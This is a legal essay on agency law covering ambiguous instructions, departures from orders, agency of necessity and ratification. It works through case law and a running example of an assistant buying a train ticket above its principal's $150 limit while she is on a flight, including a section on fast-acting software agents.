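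An agent can also create an ambiguity by reading too quickly. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with such an agent in *Canada Steamship Lines, Ltd. v. Inland Waterways Corp* (1948). A Canadian shipping company had asked a US government corporation to have castor oil "cleared" through customs at New Orleans and sent on to Montreal. Goods only passing through the United States can clear customs duty-free. Inland Waterways entered the oil as if it were for American use and paid $5,416.48 in duty, about a third of the oil's value. Canada Steamship had to reimburse Inland Waterways to get the shipment released, and the government would not refund the duty.

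The trial judge thought the instruction was ambiguous and that Inland Waterways had interpreted it reasonably. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and made Inland Waterways bear the loss. Nobody competent to handle such a shipment, with Canada Steamship's interests in mind, would have read the letter that way. There was no emergency, so an uncertain agent should have waited and asked, and the letter gave two telephone numbers to call in case of difficulty. The court emphasized the agent's duty of fidelity. When one reading of a general instruction would cost the principal a great deal and the other nothing, a loyal agent does not simply choose the expensive one.

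English law has a similar limit. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff said in the Court of Appeal that if an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it may well be right for the agent to have it clarified before acting, "if time permits". He added that modern communications made this easier.

In that case, Indian buyers bought cloves from a seller in Singapore and arranged payment through a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay once it receives the right documents. The buyers then heard that the ship and its cargo had been lost, and obtained an Indian court order stopping their bank, Punjab and Sind, from paying. European Asian Bank had already paid the seller and sought reimbursement. A case summary, *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank*, records that European Asian Bank had sent the documents to Punjab and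 Sind to ask whether it would accept them. Punjab and Sind replied unequivocally that European Asian Bank could pay the seller and would be reimbursed. Those replies, rather than Goff's remark about ambiguity, settled the dispute. The court gave judgment for European Asian Bank without a trial, so Punjab and Sind could not pass the loss on to the bank that had relied on its answers.

In a 1926 case that the UK Supreme Court describes in *Philipp*, English judges disagreed about how obvious an ambiguity must be before an agent has to ask about it. A customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the mismatch should have prompted the bank to ask which cheque he meant. The House of Lords accepted that a bank must take reasonable care in interpreting instructions, but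 held that this bank had done so.

An agent who guesses is harder to excuse when the principal is easy to reach. Courcier would have had to wait months for a reply from Philadelphia, whereas most agents today can get an answer within the hour. DeMott cautions, however, that easy communication does not make it reasonable to ask constantly. Nearly every instruction leaves something open, and a principal who has to settle all of it might as well do the job without an agent. An agent should ask when two readings are both plausible and the difference matters to the principal. It would have been sensible for Phoenix Title to write to Gardenhire about a $9,749.31 lump sum, but a letter would have been a nuisance if the buyers had only sent one $200 installment a week early.

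### Departing from a clear instruction

An agent may understand an instruction and still have good reason to think it no longer suits the principal. Courcier's lawyers made this argument in 1825 and lost, but German and Swiss law accept a version of it. Both countries' codes call the agent a mandatary or mandatee and the principal a mandator.

The German rule is section 665 of the Civil Code, in the part headed *Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*. The Swiss equivalent is article 397 of the Code of Obligations (1911), headed *Compliance with instructions*.

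| | German Civil Code, section 665 | Swiss Code of Obligations, article 397 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | The agent may depart from instructions if the conditions hold | The agent may depart *only* to the extent that the conditions hold |
| What the agent must be able to predict | The agent "may assume" that the principal would approve if aware of the facts | The agent "may safely assume" that the principal would have given permission if aware of the situation |
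| Asking | The agent must tell the principal beforehand and wait for a decision | The agent must get permission unless circumstances prevent it |
| Acting without an answer | Allowed if waiting would entail danger | Allowed if the agent could not obtain permission |
| Departing without meeting the conditions | Section 665 does not cover this, so the general rules on breach apply | If the departure harms the principal, the agent counts as having done the job only by accepting liability for the damage |

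Both codes require the agent to predict what the principal would decide if they knew the new facts, which is often different from what the principal wanted when giving the instruction. The agent also needs good grounds for this assumption, and the Swiss wording, "safely", appears to require somewhat more certainty.

Both codes require an agent to ask the principal when there is time, even if the agent is certain that the principal will say yes. The principal may know something that the agent doesn't or may prefer an option that the agent never considered. Asking also leaves the decision with the principal, whose money and plans are at stake.

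The codes differ on when an agent may depart from an instruction without first hearing from the principal. Suppose the principal is out of reach for a week and nothing bad will happen in the meantime. Under the German rule the agent has to wait, because there is no danger in delay. Read literally, the Swiss rule lets the agent depart from the instruction at once, because the agent cannot get permission during that week. A Swiss court might well answer that circumstances do not prevent an agent from getting permission if the agent can wait for it. Where delay would be harmful, the two rules lead to much the same result. "Danger" in the German rule includes threats to the principal's business interests as well as to people or property.

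Section 665 was written for unpaid agents, but section 675 extends it to people who manage someone else's affairs for pay. Whether the principal is bound to a third party depends on separate provisions about the power to represent someone, not on section 665 or article 397. An agent could therefore be justified toward the principal and still lack the power to bind them.

Courcier would probably have lost under these rules too. He could have argued that if Ritter had known the state of the French market, he would have wanted the coffee held. But Courcier would also have had to tell Ritter that he wanted to hold it and ask for a decision. His letter of April 1813 said only that he had "not been able yet to procure a sale". Ritter would have taken this to mean that nobody was buying, but witnesses said that coffee was selling easily in Bayonne. The next letter did not come until 1815.

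The common law and the two codes differ less than Washington's language suggests. American courts read an instruction in context, so when circumstances change, they may ask what the instruction meant, as the Arizona court did with Gardenhire's letter. A German court might reach the same result by asking whether the agent could depart from the instruction. All these systems lead the agent to ask when the principal is available, but they diverge when the principal cannot answer in time.

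Louisiana, whose civil code comes from the French and Spanish tradition, has another rule. The Fifth Circuit quoted an article under which an agent does not exceed authority by doing the job in a way "more advantageous to the principal" than the appointment called for. Applying this rule requires comparing the act with the instruction, but not predicting what the principal would have said. The rule did not help Inland Waterways, because it had done the job in a more expensive way.

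### Passing on information

An agent may have to tell the principal something even when the agent has nothing to ask. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires an agent to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that are material to the agent's duties. The duty covers facts the agent should have known as well as facts the agent knew. It does not apply where telling the principal would breach a superior duty to someone else, such as a duty to keep another client's secrets. The principal can also narrow the duty. For example, if the owner of a menagerie tells the agent that the price of hay is of no interest, the agent need not report it.

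In German law, section 666 similarly requires the agent to make the necessary reports and to answer questions about how the business is going.

Telling the principal is easier than asking, because the agent does not have to wait for a reply. A principal who hears the news can still change the outcome by giving a new instruction. A short letter telling Gardenhire that the buyers wanted to pay early might have been enough. The duty to inform also makes the strict rule on clear orders less harsh than it looks. Courcier could have sold the coffee as instructed while reporting that the market was bad, and Ritter could then have decided whether to send more.

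### When the principal does not answer

Agents often ask or report and hear nothing. Whether they can treat the silence as agreement depends mostly on what they told the principal.

In the Montana Supreme Court's *Coquard v. Weinstein* (1895), Weinstein had telegraphed his broker to sell 300 shares. The broker took this as an order to sell for no less than $1.90, that day's highest market price. He said he could not find a buyer, and the stock fell. He wrote to Weinstein several times about the decline, but Weinstein never told him to accept less. Weinstein later argued that the telegram had been a standing order to sell at the best price available. The court held that even if Weinstein had meant this, he could not blame the broker, because he had known how the broker was reading the telegram and had accepted that reading by letting him continue.

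Smith's letters to the savings association had a similar effect. In both cases the agent told the principal plainly how he understood the instruction, early enough for a one-line reply to correct him.

Washington explained in *Courcier* why silence should count against a principal in this position. Otherwise, a principal who heard that the agent had disobeyed could wait, then keep the profit if the agent had been right and sue if he had been wrong. But Washington insisted that the agent must first have been candid about what he had done and why. Ritter's failure to answer the agent's letter was not approval, because the agent had written that he could not obey when he had in fact chosen not to.

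The Fifth Circuit took the same approach in the castor oil case. Inland Waterways had sent Canada Steamship a copy of its instructions to the customs broker and argued that Canada Steamship should have objected. But the instructions were to pay the duty, *if any*. Canada Steamship had no reason to think any would be due, and it protested as soon as it learned of the payment.

A principal's own documents can make its silence count as approval. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the terms of an agent's appointment referred to the principals' approval of contracts. The court held that these terms could reasonably mean that the agent's contracts would bind the principals unless they gave notice that they would not perform them. If the other party had relied on that reading and the principals had not objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer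 that the principals had agreed.

In all these cases the principal was silent about something the agent had already done or was already doing, or about how the agent understood the job. Silence after a request for permission is different, because an agent who writes "May I spend more?" has shown that they think they need approval, and the principal does not give it by failing to answer. Section 665 likewise requires the agent to *wait for the decision*.

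When an agent writes, "I'll spend more unless you tell me not to by Friday," the principal's silence may count as assent if a reasonable person in the principal's position would have objected if they disagreed. Assent would be easier to show if the two had worked this way before, but hard to show if the principal never saw the message or if Friday was an hour away. An agent cannot force a principal to answer by setting a deadline the principal never agreed to, especially when the proposal goes beyond a clear limit.

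### What Ana's assistant should have done

No suitable ticket was available for $150 or less. If the assistant knew that Ana meant $150 as a ceiling, her instruction was clear. An agent does not breach an order by failing to do the impossible, so the assistant could safely have bought nothing, as long as it promptly told Ana about the new date and the $170 fare. At common law, being sure that she would approve did not justify buying the ticket.

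If she might have meant $150 as a guess about fares on the original day, the instruction was ambiguous, and the change of date should have made this obvious. If there was time, the assistant then had to ask her. Whether there was time depends on how long her flight was and how quickly the fare was likely to disappear. With a two-hour flight and plenty of seats left, the assistant should have waited for her to land. If the railway would hold a seat for a few hours without charge, holding one would have been even better.

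If the fare would have gone before Ana landed, the assistant could act on the reading that seemed most reasonable in light of her interests. That reading is harder to identify here than in the castor oil case, where one reading cost thousands of dollars and the other cost nothing. If the limit was firm, going $20 over it costs Ana a little, but she might miss the meeting if the assistant buys nothing. The assistant has a decent case for buying the $170 ticket, but only if the limit itself was ambiguous, however high the stakes.

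Under German law, the assistant could argue that the purchase was permitted even if the limit was clear. Ana had asked for the ticket to get to this meeting, so the assistant could probably assume that she would accept another $20 if she knew the facts. It would normally have had to ask her and wait, but losing the only suitable fare seems to be a danger that excuses acting first. Swiss law would probably lead to the same result, provided the assumption was safe.

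Suppose it was not, and Ana's employer would have refused to pay more than $150. Article 397 would let the assistant treat the errand as done if it covered the damage. If Ana still wanted to travel, the damage is most naturally the extra $20. If she would rather have joined the meeting by video than pay more than $150, it could be the whole fare.

Messaging Ana "I'll buy the $170 ticket unless you object by three" would not have improved the assistant's position at common law if she was in the air until five, because she could not object to a message she had not seen. A message saying only "Your train is booked" would not have been enough, because it left out the price, the one thing she had set a limit on. If the client had moved the meeting while she was still waiting to board, the assistant should have told her then, and could hardly rely on her being out of reach after saying nothing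 before she boarded.

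## Acting without asking in an emergency

Ana's assistant could not ask her about the $170 fare while she was in the air. Under the English doctrine of agency of necessity, a person who needs to act in an emergency and cannot ask first can make a contract that binds someone else without prior authority.

Judges developed the emergency rule mainly for ships. A ship's captain (the "master") is the shipowner's agent. The cargo owners have only hired the shipowner to carry their goods and have never asked the master to act for them. But a master in a foreign port with a damaged ship might have had to sell their cargo, or borrow money against it, long before a letter could reach them. One Victorian judge called the master the cargo owners' "involuntary agent".

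### The four conditions

A modern list of the conditions appears in the Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), usually known by the name of the ship, the *Choko Star*. She ran aground in an Argentine river in May 1986 with soya beans and sunflower seeds for Italy. The master signed a standard contract with a European salvage company on behalf of both the ship and the cargo, and the company refloated her. The cargo owners denied that he could sign for them. Both sides accepted that he could if four conditions held:

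1. It was necessary to take the help.
2. It was not reasonably practicable to communicate with the cargo owners or to get their instructions.
3. The master acted in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
4. It was reasonable to make that particular contract.

The salvage company argued that the master could sign a reasonable contract even if the second condition was not met. This would mean that he did not have to consult even a cargo owner's representative who was on board. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Parker imagined cargo owners who, if asked, could have named an experienced local salvor willing to work on very good terms. They would hardly have agreed in advance to accept any reasonable contract the master chose without asking them.

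The weakness of the English rule is that the third party can't see whether its conditions hold. A salvor doesn't know whether the master has tried to reach the cargo owners. Vollans points out in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that the salvor also can't rely on the master's own word about his authority. Parker accepted that a wider rule, like the one in a 1989 international convention on salvage, might be better. Masters now have wider authority to make salvage contracts for the cargo, but this change applies only to salvage.

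Being unable to reach someone does not create an emergency. *Surrey Breakdown v Knight* (Mitchell, 1998) describes a case in which thieves left a stolen car at the edge of a pond. The police asked a garage to pull it out, which it did at 4:35 in the morning. The garage then tried to recover the cost from the owner, who had no telephone. It lost because nothing had compelled it to act at that hour without the owner's permission.

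LawTeacher's *An agency may arise by necessity contract law essay* describes a wartime case in which dealers were storing furs for a buyer in Romania when the German occupation cut off communication. The dealers sold the furs even though their value was rising and the buyer was willing to wait. The court found that the sale was neither necessary nor made in good faith.

A claim to have acted as an agent of necessity can also fail when the person acted honestly but was protecting their own interests as well. In the High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a ship carrying flour to Singapore was in Batavia, now Jakarta, when Singapore fell to Japan in February 1942. The navy had banned the use of the ship's radio, and an officer wrongly told the master that no private messages could go out. The master escaped to Australia with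 the flour still on board. The shipping company charged the flour's owner £795 for the return trip, claiming that the master had acted as the owner's agent of necessity. Four of the five judges held that the owner did not have to pay, because the voyage was meant to save the ship and cargo together and not to preserve the flour.

The rule stopped the shipping company from charging its customers for a voyage it needed to make anyway, though it seems harsh on a master who did save the flour.

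### What failing to ask does to the outcome

Two nineteenth-century cases that the Court of Appeal relied on explain the second condition. In *The Hamburg* (1863), Lord Kingsdown said that the master becomes the cargo owners' agent only because the owners "have no means of expressing their wishes", so there is no necessity if they can give their own orders. The master had to try to contact them only if a reply could be expected "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), the master had pledged the cargo to pay for repairs. Given the distance between Sweden and England and the time that passed before the repairs were done, the judges decided that he should have contacted the owners first.

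*Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921) applied the same condition on land. The railway was bringing tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather delayed the ship and a strike slowed the unloading at Weymouth. By the time the tomatoes were unloaded, some had gone bad. The railway sold them locally without contacting the owner, although it could have done so. It had to pay damages because the owner should have had the chance to decide, even though selling may well have been sensible.

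*Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874) seems to reach the opposite result. A horse arrived at a station late at night and nobody collected it, so the railway put it in a livery stable. Its owner, Swaffield, would give no instructions unless the railway accepted all responsibility for storing and delivering the horse. After four months the railway delivered it to his farm and successfully sued him for the stable's charges. Thomson Reuters' *Operation of law*, an Australian teaching text, presents the case as agency of necessity, which it says requires, among other things, that contacting the owner be impossible or extraordinarily difficult. The facts don't seem to meet that requirement, since Swaffield was in touch with the railway and merely uncooperative.

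Lord Sumption gave a better explanation in the UK Supreme Court case *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012). He wrote that there was "no emergency and no agency" in *Swaffield*. The railway was a bailee, meaning it held another person's goods and had to take reasonable care of them. It could not leave the horse in the road, so Swaffield had to cover the cost of looking after it.

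The House of Lords settled this in *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (The Winson)* (1981). A ship carrying wheat to India struck a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975. Salvors took 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover, because it would otherwise have spoiled quickly. The Food Corporation of India, which owned the wheat, knew this and did not ask for delivery. It later refused to pay $110,982 of the storage costs, arguing that the salvors could have contacted it at any time.

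The salvors won. They had made the storage contracts in their own names and only wanted their money back, so it was enough that the owner knew the situation and gave no instructions. Lord Diplock suggested the answer might have been different if the warehouse had sued the Food Corporation directly, because the salvors would then have needed power to make a contract on its behalf. An unanswered message can therefore help someone who is already responsible for another person's property recover the cost of protecting it, but it does not by itself give them power to sign contracts in the owner's name.

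### Emergencies in American law

American law often doesn't need a separate doctrine for emergencies. Vollans notes that some other legal systems extend implied authority to cover them, and the American definition of actual authority makes this easy. If goods in an agent's care are suddenly at risk, it is usually reasonable for the agent to conclude that the principal wants them saved.

The Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1909) decided a case about a shipment of berries that had deteriorated badly after long delays. Another day might have made them worthless, so there was no time to find out which of several carriers was at fault or to consult a senior officer. The court thought the company had no doubt considered this when it gave its local agent his authority.

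This approach helps only someone who is already an agent. The garage that pulled the car out of the pond had no instructions from the owner to interpret. An emergency also doesn't override a clear instruction. Courcier could not rely on the collapse of the coffee market because Ritter had told him to sell immediately.

An agent that ignores an instruction in a crisis to serve the aim behind it may interfere with a plan it doesn't know about. DeMott's example of a military patrol that comes across an unguarded enemy general shows the risk. Suppose that the patrol has orders only to observe, that it can't radio its commander without giving itself away, and that the general will be gone in minutes. Capturing him would seem to help win the war, which is what the commander wants. But the commander may be reading the general's messages, be about to negotiate with him, or need the enemy to believe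 that there are no troops in the area. The patrol knows the commander's largest aim but very little about the plan for achieving it, and having only minutes to act doesn't help it know whether the commander would want the general captured.

### Uninvited help in German law

English law generally gives little protection to people who help without being asked. Lord Justice Bowen said in 1886, in a passage the UK Supreme Court has quoted, that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Many civil-law systems protect such helpers more. The German Civil Code's rules on *Agency without specific authorisation* cover anyone who looks after another person's affairs without instructions or any other right to do so.

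Suppose water is running out under a flat's door while the owner is hiking out of reach, and a neighbor calls a plumber. Section 677 requires the neighbor to act as the owner's interests require, in view of the owner's "real or presumed will". The presumed will is what the owner would want if someone could ask. The owner would clearly want the leak stopped, but probably wouldn't want the neighbor to have the kitchen floor replaced.

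Section 681 requires the neighbor to notify the owner as soon as feasible and, unless delay would be dangerous, to wait for a decision. Section 665 places a similar duty on an agent who wants to depart from instructions. Once the neighbor has shut off the water, there is normally time to ask the owner about the floor.

The owner's presumed will also determines who pays. If the intervention matched the owner's interest and real or presumed will, the neighbor can recover the expenses under section 683. If it went against the owner's will and the neighbor should have realized this, the neighbor must pay for any resulting damage under section 678, even if the work itself was careful. A neighbor who guesses wrong without being at fault owes nothing under section 678, but can't claim expenses under section 683 and can generally recover only what the owner gained. If the owner approves what the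 neighbor did, the neighbor can claim the expenses after all.

Someone trying to ward off danger is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence, which makes it less risky to help in a hurry. The owner's objection also doesn't count if, without the helper, a duty required by the public interest or a legal duty to support a relative would not have been met in time.

These sections govern the relationship between the neighbor and the owner. They don't make the owner a party to the plumber's contract, so the plumber would normally bill the neighbor. German law relies more openly than English law on predicting what someone would want, but the prediction mainly determines who bears the cost.

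### Whether instant communication has ended the doctrine

In Lord Kingsdown's time, a ship's master might wait weeks for a letter from the owners, whereas a modern master can usually message them from the bridge. If agency of necessity depends on owners having no way to express their wishes, it should now rarely arise.

Vollans disagrees with this explanation and argues that the main obstacle today is the strict test of necessity. Three of the cases give him some support. The fur dealers, the garage and the master in Batavia could not reach the owners, or reasonably thought they couldn't, but their claims failed for reasons that a telephone would not have changed. *Springer* supports the explanation he rejects, because the railway lost on the ground that it could have asked the owner, and better communication puts many more carriers in that position.

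Parker thought that even in modern conditions, a master would often be unable to contact the cargo owners because the salvage was urgent, or might not know who they were. The ship in Batavia carried goods for more than a hundred consignees, so even with a satellite phone its master could not have collected all their decisions in an afternoon. Some principals can't answer even when a message reaches them at once, because they are asleep, under anesthetic or on a plane. The second condition can cover these cases because it refers to getting instructions as well as to communicating.

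Instant communication has probably removed most of the everyday uses of the doctrine, such as selling spoiling fruit or borrowing for repairs. The doctrine still applies when an emergency leaves no time to wait for a reply or when there are too many owners to consult. It was already narrow before this change, and in 1981 Lord Diplock described English law as "economical" in recognizing it.

### Software that acts in seconds

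Software might seem to revive it. A program can notice a problem and respond in less than a second, and no user can answer a question that quickly. If it is never practicable to ask at that speed, the second condition would always hold. (Whether a program can have authority at all is a separate issue, but the argument can be tested by putting a very fast human in its place.)

Kingsdown measured the time available by the circumstances of the case, whereas under the argument it depends on how fast the agent can act. We can tell whether urgency comes from the circumstances or from the software's speed by imagining that the software pauses until its user can reply. If an intruder is copying a company's customer records at three in the morning, more records will be lost during the pause, and a human guard would face the same urgency. If the software is about to book a hotel room that has been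 available at the same price all week, nothing is lost by pausing, even though the software could finish the booking in two seconds.

The case is harder when the other side's software sets the deadline, as when a seller's program makes offers that expire after three seconds. The deadline is real, but a buyer who misses it usually loses only a bargain, whereas the older cases were about saving property from harm. A seller could also create an "emergency" whenever it wanted a buyer's software to act without consulting the buyer, so a short deadline is a poor reason to treat the buyer as bound.

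Software can also create a real danger by acting quickly. A trading program might borrow money to buy shares and then have to sell within milliseconds to avoid a large loss. The sale may be urgent by then, but there was time to ask before the first purchase. As in *The Bonaparte*, a court should look at the whole period in which the agent could have asked, not just the final moment. The user could also have said in advance what to do if the price fell, since anyone who uses a trading program knows that prices move quickly, much as Justice Washington thought a merchant knew about wars and gluts.

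Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that the law must apply at the time of each act and at the speed AI agents work. They propose a system that checks each act, while the software is running, against digital legal instruments tied to an identified person or organization. If something like this works, speed is no excuse for failing to check the limits a user has already set. But the system can't supply a decision the user hasn't made. It could establish instantly that $170 is more than $150, but not whether Ana would now agree to pay $170.

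In some ways, the speed of software weakens the case for letting it act without asking. Software can monitor for trouble all day and detect it earlier, which leaves more time for a reply. When there is no time to ask first, speed also makes it easier to take a small step and then ask. For example, software that detects an intruder can disconnect one server, alert the company, and let a person decide whether to shut down the whole business.

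### Ana on her flight

Under English law, Ana's assistant would probably fail the first condition. A higher fare and a missed meeting might have cost Ana money, but none of her property was in danger, and courts have refused to find necessity on stronger facts. The second condition, like the duty to ask, depends on whether the fare would still have been available when she landed. If the plane had Wi-Fi and the assistant never tried to message her, it would have trouble meeting that condition too. The assistant clearly acted in good faith, and $170 is a reasonable price for the trip.

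In the United States, the emergency would justify spending more only if Ana's instruction left room for it. If $150 was a firm ceiling, the assistant is in the same position as the patrol. It knows that Ana wants to attend the meeting but not why she set the limit. She may already have decided to join by video if the train cost more.

The German rules on uninvited help don't fit the assistant well, because Ana had given it instructions. They would fit a colleague who heard about the new date and bought the ticket with his own money. He could recover the $170 if the purchase matched Ana's interest and her real or presumed will. If he knew about her limit and should have realized that she meant it strictly, he could have to bear the cost himself.

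The same applies if the assistant is software that can buy the ticket in two seconds. A notice on the booking page that only two seats are left is some evidence that the fare won't last until Ana lands, but the railway has an interest in making buyers hurry, so the software should also check how quickly seats on that train have been selling.

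## How a principal adopts an unauthorized act afterwards

Ana's assistant probably had no authority under American or English law to pay $170, even though Ana was on a plane. Once she lands, she can still ratify the purchase, which would then count as authorized from the start. Sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* set out when and how a principal can ratify an act.

The principal can ratify without the third party's agreement. DeMott compares this power to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal has turned out well before deciding. In her view, the law of ratification is meant to ensure both that the principal really consented and that the result is fair to the third party, and these aims sometimes conflict.

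### Acts that a principal can adopt

Under section 4.03, a principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was acting as the principal's agent or claimed to be. Ikuta (2018), in *Flemming Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, applied this rule to an unlawful text message advertising loans. A firm called AC Referral sent it while finding customers for a marketing company, Click Media. Click Media passed customers to a second company, which passed them to three payday lenders. Kristensen, who received the text, argued that all of them had ratified it by accepting the customers such messages brought in. But AC Referral had never heard of the lenders or the second company, so it could not have been acting for them, and they could not have ratified the message.

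The actor may have no power to make deals for the principal. Kleinberger imagines an apartment-block janitor who rents a flat to a tenant, though renting flats is not part of her job. When the tenant calls about moving in, the owner replies that the janitor had no right to rent it out, but that the lease can go ahead anyway. The lease then binds both the owner and the tenant.

An agent may also act for a principal without telling anyone. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a merchant named Roberts had authority to buy wheat for himself and Keighley, Maxsted jointly, up to a certain price. He could not get it at that price, so he agreed to pay Durant more. He intended the purchase for the joint account but bought in his own name. Keighley, Maxsted approved the purchase afterwards, but nobody took delivery. Durant resold the wheat at a loss and sued Keighley, Maxsted. The House of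 Lords held the firm not liable, because a principal cannot ratify a contract unless the agent professed to be acting for someone else when making it.

The rule prevents people from claiming or acquiring a contract based on someone's private intention. Still, it seems odd to apply it against Durant, the third party, who wanted the ratification to count. English law lets an authorized agent bind a principal unknown to the third party, so the third party's surprise alone can't justify the rule.

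The second Restatement followed the English rule that an undisclosed principal cannot ratify. The third allows it, so Durant would have had a good case under that Restatement. DeMott explains the change by the principal's freedom to choose. *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals*, a 1989 article in the *McGill Law Journal*, had already proposed a rule based on how the law treats undisclosed principals whose agents have authority.

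### Words or conduct that show assent

The simplest way to ratify an act is to say so. In another of Kleinberger's examples, Sally sends Ralph to buy her a used car and tells him not to buy a foreign one. He finds a bargain on a BMW and buys it for her. When Sally hears the price, she says she'll take the car for a deal like that, which ratifies the purchase.

A principal can ratify an act through conduct alone if the conduct makes sense only on the assumption that the principal accepts the act's legal consequences. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a Colorado case that DeMott describes, the conduct had another possible explanation. A lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund that compensates clients for such losses. The other driver's insurer argued that the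 client had accepted the settlement by taking the fund's money. The court refused to treat this as ratification without looking further into the facts. Nothing in the fund's paperwork had indicated that taking its money would approve the settlement, and a client whose lawyer has stolen his money has an obvious reason to apply to the fund whether or not he likes the settlement.

Sometimes a principal must ratify in a particular form. Section 2310 of the California Civil Code, for example, requires a principal to ratify an act in the way that would have been necessary to authorize it. If an agent needed signed authorization to sell a house, the owner can't ratify the sale orally.

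In the United States, Sally's decision takes effect as soon as she expresses it, even if the car dealer never hears of it. The same is true in English and French law, but German law requires the principal to tell the agent or the third party, and Dutch law requires the principal to tell the third party. Requiring notice sounds fairer to the dealer, but DeMott points out that a principal whose own records show that it accepted the deal could later escape by proving that it never told anyone.

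### Silence

Silence about an unauthorized act, like silence about an agent's reports, counts as assent only when a principal who objected would naturally have spoken up. Suppose Kleinberger's janitor offers Felix a job as resident manager. The owner learns of the offer and knows that Felix is about to quit his present job to take it. If the owner says nothing and Felix quits, the owner has ratified the offer.

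Past dealings can also make silence count as ratification. If a principal has always rejected unwanted orders within a few days, a supplier may reasonably take a month of silence as acceptance. Under South African law, which is stricter, the principal's conduct counts as ratification only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris asks how silence can bind a person when contract law normally requires them to show agreement. After examining fifteen US Supreme Court cases, Harris concludes that ratification is a branch of agency law, which has its own grounds for holding principals responsible.

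If Felix relies on the owner's apparent approval, he may not have to prove ratification. Under section 4.08, if a principal appears to have ratified an act and a third party reasonably changes position because of that appearance, a court may stop the principal from denying the ratification. Lawyers call this estoppel. It can bind a principal who did not know all the facts, because it protects the person who relied on the apparent approval. DeMott finds it hard to say exactly where ratification by silence ends and estoppel begins.

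### Keeping the benefits

A principal can also ratify by keeping what the unauthorized act produced, but only if the principal knows where it came from. Connecticut's highest court dealt with this in *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* (1979). Mary and Walter Stefanovicz each owned a half share in a farm. LexPlug's *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* recounts that Anthony Botticello offered $75,000 for the farm and Mary rejected the offer. According to Quimbee's *Botticello v. Stefanovicz*, she said she would not sell for less than $85,000.

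Walter then agreed with Botticello on a price of $85,000 and signed a lease with an option to buy. Mary did not sign. Botticello moved in, improved the property and paid rent, some of which reached Mary. When Botticello tried to exercise the option, the couple refused to sell.

The court held that Mary was not bound. Her marriage to Walter and their joint ownership did not make him her agent, and he had never claimed to sign for her, so he had done nothing that she could ratify. She also lacked full knowledge of the circumstances, and Casebriefs' *Botticello v. Stefanovicz* emphasizes that receiving the proceeds was not enough without it. An owner would expect rent from an ordinary lease, so accepting it did not show that Mary had agreed to sell. The Connecticut Court of Appeals (1999) later quoted the test from this case, which also requires an "intent to ratify".

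Mary had refused to sell for less than $85,000, but she had not promised to sell at that price. The decision is more striking because Botticello was offering exactly $85,000, so he could have made a respectable argument that she would have said yes.

A principal who keeps a benefit without knowing its source may still have to pay for it. Suppose the janitor promises a tenant named Mike $50 a month off his rent for a year if he mows the grass, and Mike mows it four times. If the owner knew about the promise and let Mike keep mowing, Mike gets the lower rent for the year. If the owner didn't know, Mike can claim only the fair value of four mowings, a claim lawyers call restitution.

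### Who can ratify

The principal must have legal capacity, which young children and some people with serious mental impairments lack. Under section 4.04, an American principal must have existed when the agent acted but needs capacity only when ratifying. English law requires capacity at both times. DeMott sees little reason for this where the principal is a person. If someone makes a good bargain for a temporarily incapacitated patient, and the patient recovers and wants to go ahead, it is hard to see why the other side should be able to back out of a bargain it agreed to.

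In either country, a principal cannot ratify an act done before it existed. This mostly affects new companies. If a founder signs a restaurant lease in the name of a company she has not yet formed, the company can later take on the lease, but only from the date it does so. The founder stays liable to the landlord unless the landlord agrees, in the lease or afterwards, to release her.

### What the principal must know

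Under section 4.06, a principal is not bound by a ratification made without knowing the material facts and without realizing that any are missing. Many courts treat knowledge of these facts as a condition of ratification, so the person who claims that the principal ratified has to prove that the principal knew them. Under the older Restatement, ignorance was instead a ground on which the principal could later avoid the ratification.

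The two Restatements may also differ about which facts are material. Kleinberger gives the example of an agent who exceeds her authority by contracting to sell frozen orange juice. The principal approves, but neither of them knows that pests have just destroyed much of the South American crop, which makes the contract a terrible one for the seller. The older Restatement treated such facts as immaterial because they concern only whether the deal is a good one. Under the newer Restatement, materiality depends on whether the fact is relevant to the principal's consent, and Kleinberger thinks this leaves the answer unclear. The older answer seems better here. Ratification is supposed to put the principal in the same position as someone who had made the contract in person, and that person would have had to bear the loss.

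A principal cannot avoid ratification by choosing not to investigate. In a Restatement illustration that Ikuta repeats, a principal knows that a chandelier came out of an old building and approves its purchase without having anyone inspect it. The principal has accepted the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring. By contrast, Click Media knew only that AC Referral might advertise by text, and its contract required AC Referral to obey the law. Texting customers was a common way to market loans, so knowing about it gave Click Media no reason to investigate.

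In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), Nelson and Bybee, two judges of the same federal appeals court, disagreed about a harder set of facts. USA Funds owned Shyriaa Henderson's student loans. It hired Navient to manage its loans, and Navient hired debt collectors. Henderson said the collectors called her every 30 to 40 minutes, with recorded messages, on a number she had never given them. USA Funds' audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 found that collectors had called borrowers on numbers the borrowers had not agreed to be called on. The auditors noted "improper collection practices" and recommended corrective action, but Navient kept using the same collectors. USA Funds did not object and continued to take the payments.

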